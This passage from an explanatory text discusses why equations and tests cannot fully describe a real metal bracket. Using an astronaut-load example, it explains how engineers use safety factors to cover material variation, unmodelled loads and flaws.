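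But these equations describe an ideal bracket. Engineers can use the exact definition of multiplication in a proof about a processor, but no such definition exists for a particular piece of metal. Engineers estimate its strength from statistics on other pieces, its dimensions differ slightly from the drawing, and it may contain a flaw that inspectors missed. The three simulations also leave out heat, vibration, corrosion and forces at other points unless an engineer adds them.

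Tests have similar limits. Breaking a bracket shows how much load that copy could carry in one direction on one day, but not how the next copy will behave after five years in service.

Engineers use safety factors to cover some of this uncertainty. In the example, the astronaut's push raised the stress by a third, and the factor of 1.4 left enough reserve for the bracket to survive. If the missing load had doubled the stress to 900 MPa, the bracket would probably have broken, however well the manufacturer had controlled the metal.
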